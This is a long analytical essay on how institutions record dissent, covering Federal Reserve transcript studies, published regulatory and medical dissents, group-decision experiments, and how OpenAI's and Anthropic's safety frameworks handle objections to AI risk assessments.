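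Recent changes offer some natural tests. If the State Department has stopped mentioning the channel at orientation, it could compare how often diplomats who joined before and after the change use it in their first few years. The NRC could compare rulings under its old and new timetables, but it has only about ten cases a year. If the share of objections it upholds had fallen from 30% to 10%, a standard statistical test would need about 60 cases under each timetable to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the drop, which means waiting until about 2032.

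## What happens to dissent when deliberations are published

When Congress demanded the Kabul cable in 2023, the State Department argued that handing it over would discourage future dissent. A single release can't show whether that is true, but the Federal Reserve is a better test because it changed its disclosure rules abruptly and had kept transcripts from before the change. Its Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates. The seven governors and the presidents of the 12 regional Federal Reserve banks all join the discussion, but only 12 of the 19 can vote at any one meeting.

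### How the Fed's transcripts became public

Staff had taped FOMC meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes. Members knew about the tapes but thought staff erased them afterwards. In fact, staff first typed up a nearly word-for-word transcript and filed a copy. Most members found out about the transcripts in October 1993, while Representative Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open.

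Chairman Alan Greenspan opposed publication, telling Congress that the committee could not work effectively if members had to worry that their "half-thought-through" ideas would soon become public. LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017), a blog post that disputes his fears, quotes his warning that releasing transcripts would make the meetings "nearly unproductive". The Fed soon agreed to release the old transcripts with a five-year delay. In February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings, which had looked likely since late 1993.

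Researchers can therefore compare how members talked when they thought the discussion was private with how they talked when they knew outsiders would eventually read it. The comparison is more useful because the change came from political pressure. If the members had chosen to publish because they already agreed about most things, a later drop in dissent would be weak evidence about the effect of publication. The Fed had already been publishing the votes and a short summary that did not attribute remarks to individuals, so the comparison measures what happened when it added a verbatim record with names, released five years after each meeting.

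### Fewer objections to the chairman

In this period Greenspan would propose an interest rate and then ask the other members for their views. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the transcripts of 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997 to record whether each member agreed with him. Members were less likely to voice disagreement after 1993, even accounting for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. An earlier version with the same title, Meade and Stasavage (2004), found this effect for disagreement over both the interest rate and the "bias", the committee's leaning on where rates should go next.

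In a summary of their work, Meade and Stasavage report that they found no change in voting after transcripts were published. They expected this, because votes were public both before and after. If members had found more to agree about in the calmer economy of the mid-1990s, dissenting votes should have fallen too. Meade and Stasavage also expected members to become less willing to argue against a proposal and then vote for it, since outsiders could now spot the inconsistency, and the data were consistent with this.

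The check on votes is weaker than it looks because dissenting votes were rare. In *The FOMC*, Meade (2005) counted 732 votes between 1989 and 1997, of which about 55 (7.5%) were dissents. A fall in the dissent rate from 9% in the first half of the period to 6% in the second would have been too small to distinguish from chance.

The best available estimate of how much disagreement fell comes from *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), which covers 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. It counts a member as disagreeing if the rate she wanted differed from the chair's by at least a quarter of a percentage point. Before the change, governors disagreed 29% of the time. Afterwards, disagreement fell by about ten percentage points for the average governor and four for the average regional president. Because the data span five chairs and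 a range of economic conditions, these estimates depend more on statistical controls than the 1989–97 comparison does.

Even before the transcripts were public, the published votes understated disagreement considerably. In Meade's corrected figures, voting members spoke against Greenspan's rate proposal 11.8% of the time, or about 86 times. The original article put the rate at 28%, so older accounts overstate the gap. Members cast only about 55 dissenting votes, so they must have voted for the proposal after at least 31 of those objections. Meade suggests that members may have dissented formally only when they disagreed strongly, because they thought frequent dissents would weaken the Fed or because the chairman had to defend the decision before Congress. Some may also have spoken up to influence the next meeting rather than the current one.

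### Newcomers prepared more and argued less

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, studied the same event but measured more than disagreement. They followed the 19 members serving in October 1993, using meetings from four years before the change to four years after. They also split each meeting into its two main parts. In the economic discussion, members give their reading of the economy, mostly from prepared notes. In the policy discussion, they respond to the chairman's proposal and to one another.

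After 1993, the average member spoke about 30% more words in the policy discussion but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members also cited 45% more numbers. They seem to have read out longer prepared remarks and interrupted one another less.

Many other things could have changed the meetings at around the same time, so Hansen and colleagues made a second comparison, using a method called difference-in-differences. They reasoned that a member who is new to the Fed has more to gain or lose from outsiders' opinions than a veteran, whose reputation is already settled. If publication works through reputation, it should affect newcomers more. Suppose, with invented figures, that newcomers go from asking four questions a meeting to one, while veterans go from four to three. A calmer economy might explain the drop of one question that both groups share, but it does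 not easily explain the newcomers' further drop of two.

Newcomers prepared more for the economic discussion. Compared with a colleague who had 20 more years at the Fed, a newcomer increased her use of numbers by an extra 48% of the committee's earlier average. She also covered a wider range of topics. But in the policy discussion she cut her statements by an extra 34% and her questions by an extra 52%, and kept to fewer topics. Her predicted chance of agreeing with Greenspan rose by about three percentage points relative to the veteran's. Hansen and colleagues call the extra preparation a discipline effect and the reluctance to stand out a conformity effect.

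As a further check, they ran the comparison on earlier meetings, as if the change had happened in October 1990. They found almost no significant differences between newcomers and veterans, which makes it less likely that the two groups were already diverging before the actual change.

Newer members had also felt these pressures when meetings were private. Hansen and colleagues quote Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, as saying in a book published six years before the change that a young president with a career to think about and a family to feed "tends to be more moderate in his opposition to Governors".

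### Why the verdicts differ

The conclusions of two studies conflict less than they seem to. Meade and Stasavage found that openness had hindered free deliberation and might have let Greenspan's views dominate, while Hansen and colleagues found that the benefits of preparation probably outweighed the harm from conformity.

Meade and Stasavage asked whether publication reduced disagreement across the whole committee, while Hansen and colleagues mainly asked whether it changed newcomers more than veterans. If publication made every member equally cautious, only Meade and Stasavage's method would detect it. But they measured only disagreement, so their results could provide evidence against publication but could hardly show a benefit from better preparation.

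The studies also measured dissent differently. Meade and Stasavage used a record of what each member said about the chairman's proposal. Hansen and colleagues trained a computer model on such records to predict how likely a member was to be dissenting from the topics she talked about. On that measure, they found no clear change for the committee as a whole. When they compared newcomers and veterans using Meade and Stasavage's measure, the difference was in the expected direction but not statistically significant. The fall in newcomers' questions and statements is therefore better established than the estimated fall in their dissent.

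The favourable overall verdict depends on a measure of influence that works somewhat like ranking web pages by their links. A member scores highly if her colleagues, especially influential ones, later talk about the topics she raised. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan from one meeting to the next rose by 2% to 12% relative to veterans', depending on how the researchers measured similarity. But a newcomer could lead her colleagues to discuss car sales and still not voice her doubts about the interest rate. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not show that monetary policy improved.

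Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate whether openness improved members' advice. In their model, a correct recommendation favours tighter policy in a boom or easier policy in a recession. They estimated each member's leanings, knowledge and concern for reputation, then calculated what she would have recommended under each disclosure rule. Openness led to better recommendations overall and in recessions, though secrecy did better in booms. Openness helped mainly because members who habitually leaned towards high or low rates suppressed the habit to look competent and unbiased.

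If this is right, some of the dissent that disappeared after 1993 was of little use, because a member who always wants higher rates adds little by saying so again. But the conclusion relies on a simplified model with two states of the economy and two possible recommendations. The model also assumes that before 1993 the public saw only the decision, although the Fed was publishing votes. Iaryczower and colleagues tested formal votes separately and thought this simplification did not introduce a significant bias.

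### What else changed at the Fed

President Clinton appointed several academic economists as governors during the 1990s, which could have made the discussion more technical even without publication. In 1993 the economist John Taylor published a simple rule relating interest rates to inflation and output, which may have narrowed the debate at central banks everywhere. Greenspan may also have become more dominant. Hansen and colleagues followed the same members before and after the change, which controls for the new appointments but not for Taylor's rule or any increase in Greenspan's dominance.

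After 1993 the Fed also began to edit the transcripts lightly for readability. If editors removed short interjections, the average member would appear to make fewer statements even if nobody had become more cautious. This weakens the evidence from the simple before-and-after counts. It affects the comparison of newcomers with veterans less, unless editors cut newcomers' interjections more often.

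Some disagreement may have moved from the meetings into private conversations. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, wrote that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. A governor who had already objected in private had less reason to repeat the objection for the transcript. Disagreement fell more among governors than among regional presidents, which fits this explanation, though Iaryczower and colleagues also estimate that governors cared more about their reputations. Private visits cannot explain the change in newcomers' behaviour, since Hansen and colleagues found stronger results when they left the governors out.

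Together, the studies give good evidence that publishing transcripts made FOMC meetings more scripted, and reasonable evidence that it reduced spoken disagreement. They do not establish whether it made the decisions worse.

### Dissents published with the decision

Unlike a transcript, which records people thinking aloud, a regulatory commissioner's dissent is a finished text written for outsiders. Members of US bodies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can publish dissents under their own names when the commission adopts a rule. These dissents can't improve the vote they accompany, but judges can use them later.

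In 2004 the SEC voted three to two to require many mutual funds to have an independent chair. The two dissenters argued that the commission should have considered letting each fund tell investors whether its chair was independent and leaving the decision to them. The US Chamber of Commerce sued, and in 2005 a federal appeals court sent the rule back, partly because the SEC had not properly considered this alternative. The dissenters' reasons identified the missing alternative, whereas the vote count alone would have shown the judges only that the commission was divided. One case does not show how often judges use dissents in this way. Commissioners also know that opponents of a rule may sue, and they may write a dissent partly to help those opponents.

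Medical guideline panels rarely publish minority statements. One exception involved an American guideline on high blood pressure, published in the winter of 2013–14. The panel raised the target for systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, from below 140 to below 150 for most people aged 60 or over. Five of its 17 members objected. The panel acknowledged in the guideline that it was not unanimous, but the five published their full case in a different medical journal. They thought the evidence was too weak to justify relaxing the target and feared that doctors would undertreat people at high risk of strokes and heart attacks.

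In 2015 a large trial found that aiming for a systolic blood pressure below 120 instead of below 140 reduced deaths and serious heart problems among people at high risk. This supports the dissenters' general view that lower targets save lives, but the trial did not compare 140 with 150. In 2017 American cardiology societies recommended below 130 for most adults, while two other physicians' organisations kept the target of below 150 for most people over 60. A doctor who had read the dissent in 2014 would have known which patients the argument was about, and might have been less surprised by how far later experts diverged than one who had read only the panel's recommendation.

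### The case for speaking with one voice

Expert bodies have reasons to publish a single agreed view. People who rely on the advice need to know what to do, and open disagreement may make the body easier to ignore. Members may also speak more freely if they know their arguments will stay private.

The need for clear guidance is a good reason to publish a clear decision, but a panel can publish a dissent alongside it. The FOMC still sets one interest rate when its vote is split. The blood-pressure panel could state one target and explain in a separate section why five members preferred another. Leaving out the dissent is more useful when people must all act the same way at once, as in an evacuation, because some may follow the dissenters. A doctor treating one patient does not face that problem, and the reasons for the disagreement may help her judge whether the patient is an exception.

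Dissent can weaken a body's authority, as the SEC found in court. Whether that is harmful depends on whether the decision deserved to stand. There is less evidence that regular dissent damages an institution as a whole. Meade reports that members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee dissented in 17% of their votes in the years after mid-1998, more than twice the FOMC's rate. This suggests that a central bank can function with frequent public dissent, though the comparison doesn't measure public trust.

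Public consensus may also hide more disagreement than outsiders suspect. Meade cites a study of the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s that found dissent in 9% of official decisions but in 40% of the justices' private conference votes. A lawyer at the time who relied on the published decisions would have greatly overestimated how settled the law was.

The argument that publication inhibits frank discussion has the strongest evidence, but that evidence comes from the release of full transcripts. Meade and Stasavage found no effect on votes, and none of the FOMC studies tested the effect of publishing a dissent that its author wrote to be made public. The FOMC research therefore does not support withholding written dissents.

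### Votes, reasons, names and transcripts

An organisation can publish the vote, the reasons, the names and the full transcript separately, and it can release each immediately or after a delay. People arguing about transparency often treat these as one choice.

Publishing the vote is easy and shows whether a decision was close, but it leaves out members who objected and then went along. It may also change how members vote. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* uses a theoretical model and a laboratory experiment to compare committees under three rules: complete secrecy, public votes, and public votes with public discussion. In the model, both kinds of openness stop members from pooling what they know, but they also make a committee less likely to change things when it should leave them as they are. Error rates in the laboratory largely followed these predictions. An organisation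 considering an irreversible step might accept that trade-off, since it can usually take the step later if waiting turns out to be a mistake.

Reasons are more useful than a vote count to anyone who has to act on a decision or review it, and they can be published without names. Before 1993, the FOMC's published summaries described the discussion without attributing remarks to anyone. But without attribution, readers cannot tell how qualified the objector was, as with the doubts about drones in the 2002 white paper on Iraq. A body could publish the dissenter's specialism without her name, but on a small panel her colleagues, and perhaps outsiders, would soon work out who she was.

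Publishing members' names makes them answerable for their advice, but it also exposes those with the least secure reputations. The FOMC studies cannot separate the effects of the names and the verbatim text on the change after 1993, because the Fed introduced both together. The Fed did not try an unattributed transcript, which might have made newcomers less cautious.

A full transcript is the most valuable record for historians but probably the most harmful to open discussion. At the Bank of England, committee members debated freely on the first day of each meeting, and on the second day they read out prepared explanations of how they would vote. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. Hansen and colleagues favour this arrangement because it encourages members to prepare without exposing their half-formed ideas. However,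 historians may never learn which objections members raised on the first day and dropped before the second.

Delaying publication helps most when the danger comes from immediate reactions, such as traders moving money in response to a stray remark. It helps less with members' concerns about their reputations, since many will still be working when the text appears. Five years was not long enough to prevent the changes at the FOMC, and the studies do not show whether eight or 30 would have been. Historians can wait for the transcript, but delay makes a dissent useless to people who need the reasons soon, such as a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a disputed drug like eteplirsen or a court reviewing a new rule.

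## What experiments on groups show about dissent

The Federal Reserve studies could measure how often members disagreed, but not whether disagreement led to better interest rates, because nobody knows for certain which rates were right. Psychologists avoid this difficulty by giving groups a problem with a known best answer. They can also arrange who disagrees with whom.

### The hidden-profile task

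Many of these experiments use a hidden profile, a problem in which each member of a group holds different facts and only the pooled facts reveal the best option. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) illustrates this with three people choosing between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, all equally convincing, so A is the better choice. Everyone knows the four facts for B and one of the facts for A. Each person also knows two facts for A that the others don't. Each person therefore sees three facts for A and four for B, and prefers B.

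They would discover this if they told each other everything. Stasser and Titus expected groups to fail for two reasons. A fact that three people know has three chances of coming up, and people tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer. Suppose each person has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know for B and a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know for A. Each fact for B then has a 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, chance of coming up, so the group discusses 3.5 of the four on average. The shared fact for A comes up about 66% of the time and each of the other six only 30%, so the group discusses about 2.5 of the seven. The conversation seems to favour B, although nobody has learned anything new about B.

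Stasser and Titus tested this with university students, who met in groups of four to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and his rivals had four each. When every member had read all the facts, 83% of 18 groups chose A. When the researchers divided A's good points among the members, only 18% of 38 groups chose him, even though the students knew that others might have facts they lacked. Discussion tended to reinforce the mistake. In groups where every member's facts favoured B, support for B rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% afterwards.

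The researchers also tried to create disagreement by giving half of each group facts that favoured B and the other half facts that favoured C. Only 12% of these groups chose A, compared with 24% of groups steered towards B alone. But *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) cites an estimate that at most 15 of the 57 groups had the intended mix of opinions, so the experiment was a weak test of whether disagreement helps.

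### Disagreement when nobody has the right answer

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked people for their preferences, then formed groups based on those preferences. Students in Munich each played a member of an airline's selection committee choosing one of four pilots. Based on all the information, one pilot was clearly best, with seven good points and three bad, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only three good and three bad points for the best pilot, and four good and two bad for each of the others.

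The students studied the facts and privately wrote down their choices. The experimenters then sorted the students into groups of three. The final analysis covered 135 groups in six conditions.

| How the group started | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| Every member had all the facts | 100% |
| All three preferred the same wrong pilot | 7% |
| Two preferred one wrong pilot, the third another | 28% |
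| All three preferred different wrong pilots | 25% |
| Two preferred the same wrong pilot, the third the best one | 65% |
| Two preferred different wrong pilots, the third the best one | 59% |

Disagreement helped even when nobody began with the right answer. Of the groups that disagreed but had no supporter of the best pilot, 12 of 46 (26%) chose him, compared with two of the 28 (7%) that started out unanimous. In videos of the discussions, the groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, against 15 for the unanimous ones, and brought up 71% of the facts rather than 54%. One unanimous group compared preferences and finished without mentioning any facts. The groups that disagreed may have chosen better because, while arguing over the wrong pilots, they also heard more about the right one.

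A dissenter can therefore improve a decision even if her recommendation is wrong. An organisation that judges dissenters only by how often they are right will overlook this benefit.

But the result depends on small numbers. If one more unanimous group had chosen the best pilot, the difference between 7% and 26% would no longer have been statistically significant. In a 2002 experiment by several of the same researchers, groups with a single dissenter solved a hidden profile only 5% of the time, compared with 0% for unanimous groups. Klocke (2007) did find that initial disagreement improved decisions when groups received no special help. He also tried two interventions that got groups to share more information, but their decisions were no better.

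Having a member who preferred the best pilot made a larger difference, raising the success rate from 26% to 62%. But the experimenters couldn't assign anyone to hold that view, so they used students who had chosen the best pilot even though the facts they were given made him look mediocre. These students may have been unusually independent or persuasive.

The researchers also designed the task so that most members would start out wrong. This makes it a good test of whether disagreement can correct a mistaken majority, but it doesn't show how often a real committee's majority is mistaken. When the majority is right, dissent may only slow the group down, or even lead it to abandon a good decision.

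De Dreu and Weingart (2003) also note that the benefits of disagreement to group decisions break down quickly as conflict grows more intense. The arguments over the Starliner capsule, which some participants remembered as shouting matches, may have been intense enough to lose those benefits.

### Sincere dissent and devil's advocates

If nobody on a committee disagrees, the chair can ask someone to play devil's advocate. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, suspected this would work less well than real disagreement. She describes two experiments on the question in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

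In the earlier experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for an injured person, and Nemeth knew from earlier trials that everyone would favour a low figure. The messages each participant saw from the other three were scripted. In one version, all three agreed with her. In the others, one of them argued for a high figure, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were the same in both cases.

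Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Facing a devil's advocate made participants more one-sided, and they came up with more arguments for the low figure they already preferred.

The later experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether a devil's advocate would do better if the rest of the group knew her real opinion. In one version the group knew she disagreed with what she was arguing, in another they knew she believed it, and in a third they didn't know what she thought. The groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. All three kinds of devil's advocate performed about equally. Only a sincere dissenter led participants to produce more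 solutions, and more creative ones.

The most surprising comparison is between the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate who believed her own argument. Both used the same words, and the others knew that both meant them. They differed only in that the experimenter had asked one to play a role. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone in a role because they can't hope to change her mind. George Ball was in much the same position in the debates over Vietnam. If Nemeth's result applies to cabinet-level officials, being labeled a devil's advocate weakened his arguments even among people who knew he was sincere.

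Nemeth measured what people thought and how many ideas they had, rather than whether they made the right decision. Other research on decisions is more favourable to devil's advocates. De Dreu and Weingart cite a 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk, which combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. In an experiment described in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions on a hidden-profile task than groups that discussed it freely. They also had more personal friction, which could make a decision harder to carry out.

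These findings are compatible, because a devil's advocate can be better than no opposition and still worse than a sincere dissenter. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) compared the two using 201 employees and managers, looking at whether groups sought out information that supported what they already believed. Groups whose members really disagreed did this less than groups with a devil's advocate. A chair who appoints a devil's advocate probably does better than one who hears no objections, but she shouldn't give that title to someone who already disagrees.

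### Expecting to justify a judgement

Advisers who contribute to a dissent record also know that someone may later ask them to defend what they wrote. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on this kind of accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that it improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. Before they form an opinion, people have to learn that they will need to explain themselves. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reasoned rather than about any specific outcome. It also helps if people don't know what the audience wants to hear.

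In an experiment published in 1983, Tetlock tested whether it matters when people learn that they will have to justify a judgment. Participants read the evidence from a murder case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who didn't have to justify their verdict gave too much weight to the evidence they read first. Those who learned before reading that they would have to justify it avoided this error. Those who learned only after reading did no better than those who never had to justify theirs, because they had already read the evidence carelessly.

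In a 1989 experiment, Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger asked people for their views on controversial political issues. When people expected to explain themselves to someone whose politics they knew, they shifted their stated views towards that person's. When they didn't know the listener's politics, they considered more sides of the question. But if they had already committed to a position, they spent most of their effort defending it.

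These results may help explain why newer members of the Fed's committee prepared more but argued less once they knew that transcripts would become public. They couldn't know what every future reader would think, which was a reason to prepare carefully, but they did know which rate Greenspan wanted, which was a reason not to argue for a different one.

The same record could therefore produce careful advice or self-defence. An adviser who knows from the start that an informed reviewer will read her reasoning has an incentive to examine it. A manager who must answer an objection after announcing her decision is more likely to look for arguments that she was right. This is a good reason to have someone else rule on the objection, as the NRC does with its panels and senior officials. According to Lerner and Tetlock, even well-timed accountability can lead people to give weight to irrelevant details,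 perhaps because they want to show that they considered everything.

### Writing before the discussion

Having members write down their choices privately is not enough to solve a hidden profile. The students in Stasser and Titus's experiment and in Schulz-Hardt's did this before they met, and most of the groups whose facts were divided among members still chose the wrong candidate. The experimenters kept the forms, so nobody had to respond to a colleague's written view. Neither experiment included groups that wrote nothing, so they can't show whether writing helped a little.

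*The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* (2018), by Julia Minson, Jennifer Mueller and Richard Larrick, tested this more directly by comparing pairs of people who estimated quantities separately before discussing them with pairs who went straight into discussion. When partners had made their own estimates first, talking helped them catch very large errors, and on other questions they did about as well as if they had averaged their answers. Pairs who went straight into discussion were much less accurate because they considered a narrower range of answers. This supports recording separate estimates first, at least for questions with numerical answers, such as the probability that a system will cause severe harm.

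When facts are scattered among a group's members, writing down facts seems more useful than writing down preferences. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, which summarises a 2004 review, reports that people who try to recall relevant information before a meeting are more likely to mention facts that only they know. In the *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* experiment, participants who listed and organised all the information about each option were more likely to identify the best and worst ones. They worked individually, so the experiment shows that the method helps people use facts they have received, but not that it gets a group to share them.

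Announcing preferences first can lead to worse decisions. Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found in 2010 that people who first learned the other members' preferences paid less attention to the facts that followed and solved fewer hidden profiles. A committee could avoid this by collecting written preferences in advance and revealing them only after members have exchanged facts.

In the *Behavioral Scientist* interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggested a more demanding exercise, in which people are asked to write pages on why a decision is wrong. She thinks this comes close to sincere dissent, but that is her opinion rather than an experimental result. Her own finding about devil's advocates gives some reason to doubt it, since the writers would also be arguing a case because someone had asked them to.

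### The missing experiment

The experiments tested whether disagreement existed, whether anyone voiced it, or how people thought when they expected to explain themselves. None compared groups that recorded an objection with groups that heard the same objection but did not record it. Most participants were students with little at stake. Nobody risked a promotion by disagreeing, and no group had to face the consequences of its decision. Participants in Munich each received nine euros and could also win a voucher for a music CD if their group chose correctly.

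An experiment on recording could borrow the Munich method. Groups of three managers would decide whether to release a product, with the facts for and against divided among the members. Researchers would collect private opinions before forming the groups, so that each group has two members who favour release and one who opposes it. One of the two in favour would chair the meeting and make the decision.

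The researchers would then randomly choose one of three rules for each group and announce it before the meeting:

- The dissenter makes her case aloud, and nobody takes notes.
- She also writes a page of reasons, which the chair reads before deciding. The experimenter then shreds it in front of everyone.
- She writes the same kind of page, but the experimenter keeps it with the chair's decision, and an outside panel later questions both of them.

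Researchers could see what writing adds by comparing speaking with writing a page that is then shredded. Comparing the shredded page with one that is kept and later reviewed would show what the record and the review add. Without the shredded page, researchers couldn't tell whether a benefit came from clearer arguments or from people knowing that someone would check.

An experiment should include cases where the majority is right and cases where it is wrong. If the majority were always wrong, a rule that made every chair give in to the dissenter would look perfect. Suppose that keeping a written record of the dissent raised the share of correct decisions from 30% to 45% when the majority was wrong, but lowered it from 95% to 90% when the majority was right. If both kinds of error were equally harmful, the record would be worthwhile only where majorities are wrong more than a quarter of the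 time. If a mistaken release did three times as much damage as a mistaken delay, that threshold would fall to 10%.

Researchers would need about 160 groups under each rule, or more than 1,400 people in all, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the rise from 30% to 45%. They would need about 435 groups under each rule to have the same chance of detecting the fall from 95% to 90%. With fewer groups, they could easily detect the benefit of recording but miss the harm.

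The researchers would have to count every group with a private dissenter, including groups where the dissenter decided not to write or speak. If expecting to be questioned deterred the less confident dissenters, comparing only the completed pages would make recording look better than it was. Independent readers who didn't know which rule applied could also compare each dissenter's private opinion with the page she gave the chair, to see whether the prospect of a permanent record led her to soften her view.

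Researchers would find it harder to reproduce what an adviser at work stands to lose by disagreeing. They could recruit teams from a single employer and have members' real superiors chair the meetings, but disagreement would probably already be fairly safe at an employer willing to take part.

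## What AI companies' rules require to be recorded

Companies that build powerful AI systems have written rules about who assesses a system's dangers and what they must record. These rules are promises, and a company's staff may not always follow them. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, has acknowledged that it fell short of its safety policy several times in the policy's first year. For example, it finished one round of evaluations three days late and ran some others without basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and outsiders know about them because it chose to publish them.

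### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* deals with AI capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The main advisers are the members of the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company.

Before a release, staff test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The group then either decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or asks for more evidence. If the model has crossed one, a Safeguards Report describes how the harm could happen, how well the safeguards work, what risk remains, and any notable limitations of the information. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them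 inadequate and propose alternatives.

OpenAI describes the finding about a threshold as a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, so two competent members of the group could read the same test results differently. The framework has no voting rule, and the chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so she settles such disputes. If the group had nine members and six thought the safeguards were too weak, the chair could still, under the current text, record a recommendation to release the model as the group's own.

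OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's chair and members. Members serve one-year terms and he can reappoint them, so a member who wants another term depends on the person whose release she may oppose. The chief executive or his designee also makes the final decision on a release and accepts any remaining risk. He can decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

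OpenAI promises to document the relevant reports made to the group and the group's "decision and reasoning". It does not give dissenting members the right to add their own reasons. The record might include them anyway, but one that gave only the chair's reasoning would satisfy the rule. By comparison, the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq printed the State Department analysts' dissent under their bureau's name.

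OpenAI may be more likely to keep a record of an outside expert's objection than of a group member's. The group can ask independent experts for opinions on the evidence, and these become part of the analysis it receives. OpenAI has promised to document relevant reports, so it would probably have to keep a critical opinion of this kind. A member who made the same point in a meeting would have no assurance that it would be recorded.

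The rules also require little to be recorded about overrides. OpenAI says it will publish its reasoning for major deployments, along with test results, though it may summarise or redact them. It does not promise to say whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended something else. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. An employee could notice an override by comparing the recommendation with what the company released, but might not learn either side's reasons.

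Board members can demand a report, but nobody has to tell them that the group was divided, so they may not know to ask for one. Similarly, Arnold Aldrich never asked about the O-rings before the Challenger launch because nobody had told him about the disagreement over them.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for letting the chair and the chief executive decide. If any member could hold up a release, her dissent would become a veto, and the company might need to act fast when a new danger appears. The framework has a fast track for such emergencies. But a member can write a page of reasons without delaying the decision, so the need for speed doesn't explain why the rules don't provide for written dissents.

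### The path of a Risk Report at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centers on Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, requires each report to cover all publicly deployed models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic must explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

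Specialists inside the company draft a report and ask colleagues to look for weaknesses in the methods and gaps in the evidence. They usually also consult trusted outsiders. The report, the internal feedback and any outside comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.

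After approving the report, they must promptly send it to the board with their decision and the internal feedback. The same papers go to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose Anthropic's directors. Anthropic's promise is stronger than OpenAI's. If a researcher writes that the tests missed a danger, her criticism should reach the board even if the chief executive rejects it.

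The policy does not say whether the board must see the dissenter's own words or only a summary, so her criticism could be softened before it reaches the board, as warnings often were at NASA. The policy also does not require anyone to answer it. Anthropic's process is therefore closer to a reporting procedure than to a resolution procedure like the NRC's.

The board also usually hears about the criticism after the decision. The one exception is when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The board and the Trust must then approve the Risk Report. Requiring more approval here is sensible, because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument tempting.

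Many important decisions are made between Risk Reports. When Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors, it publishes a separate analysis of the relevant risks. The policy does not say that this analysis must go through internal feedback and then to the board, as a Risk Report does. An employee who objects to a particular release might not be formally asked for her comments until months later.

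If Anthropic starts using a more dangerous model internally between reports, the policy requires the next Risk Report to explain how the company made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given what it has learned since. This could help the company learn from its objectors if someone compares the outcome with what they wrote at the time, but the policy doesn't require that comparison.

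Anthropic has also narrowed access to the full evidence. Earlier versions of its rules required it to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have regular security clearance. Since July 2026 it has had to share the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, while the rest of the staff with regular clearance get a minimally redacted version. Anthropic explains the change by saying that some of the material is highly sensitive and that the company is growing. Both are fair reasons, but an employee without full access could end up in the position of Brian Jones, who had to argue about Iraqi weapons without seeing the report that supposedly settled the question.

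### Breaking the rules and getting the answer wrong

An employee at Anthropic has much stronger rights if she thinks someone broke the policy. She can report it anonymously and has a choice of recipients. Anthropic must investigate promptly, document her report and its findings, and update the board quarterly, including on reports it could not substantiate. Anthropic says it also published an updated reporting policy in March 2026 that lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation.

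OpenAI similarly promises to track and investigate reported violations of its framework. Neither company promises to do the same with the concerns of an employee who thinks everyone followed the rules but reached the wrong conclusion. She may believe that a test was too easy, or that a risk estimated at 5% was really 20%. Anthropic will invite her comments on a Risk Report but has no duty to investigate them.

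Each year, Anthropic has outside auditors check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. A similar check would probably have cleared the Challenger launch, because the Thiokol engineers were disputing a judgement rather than reporting a broken rule.

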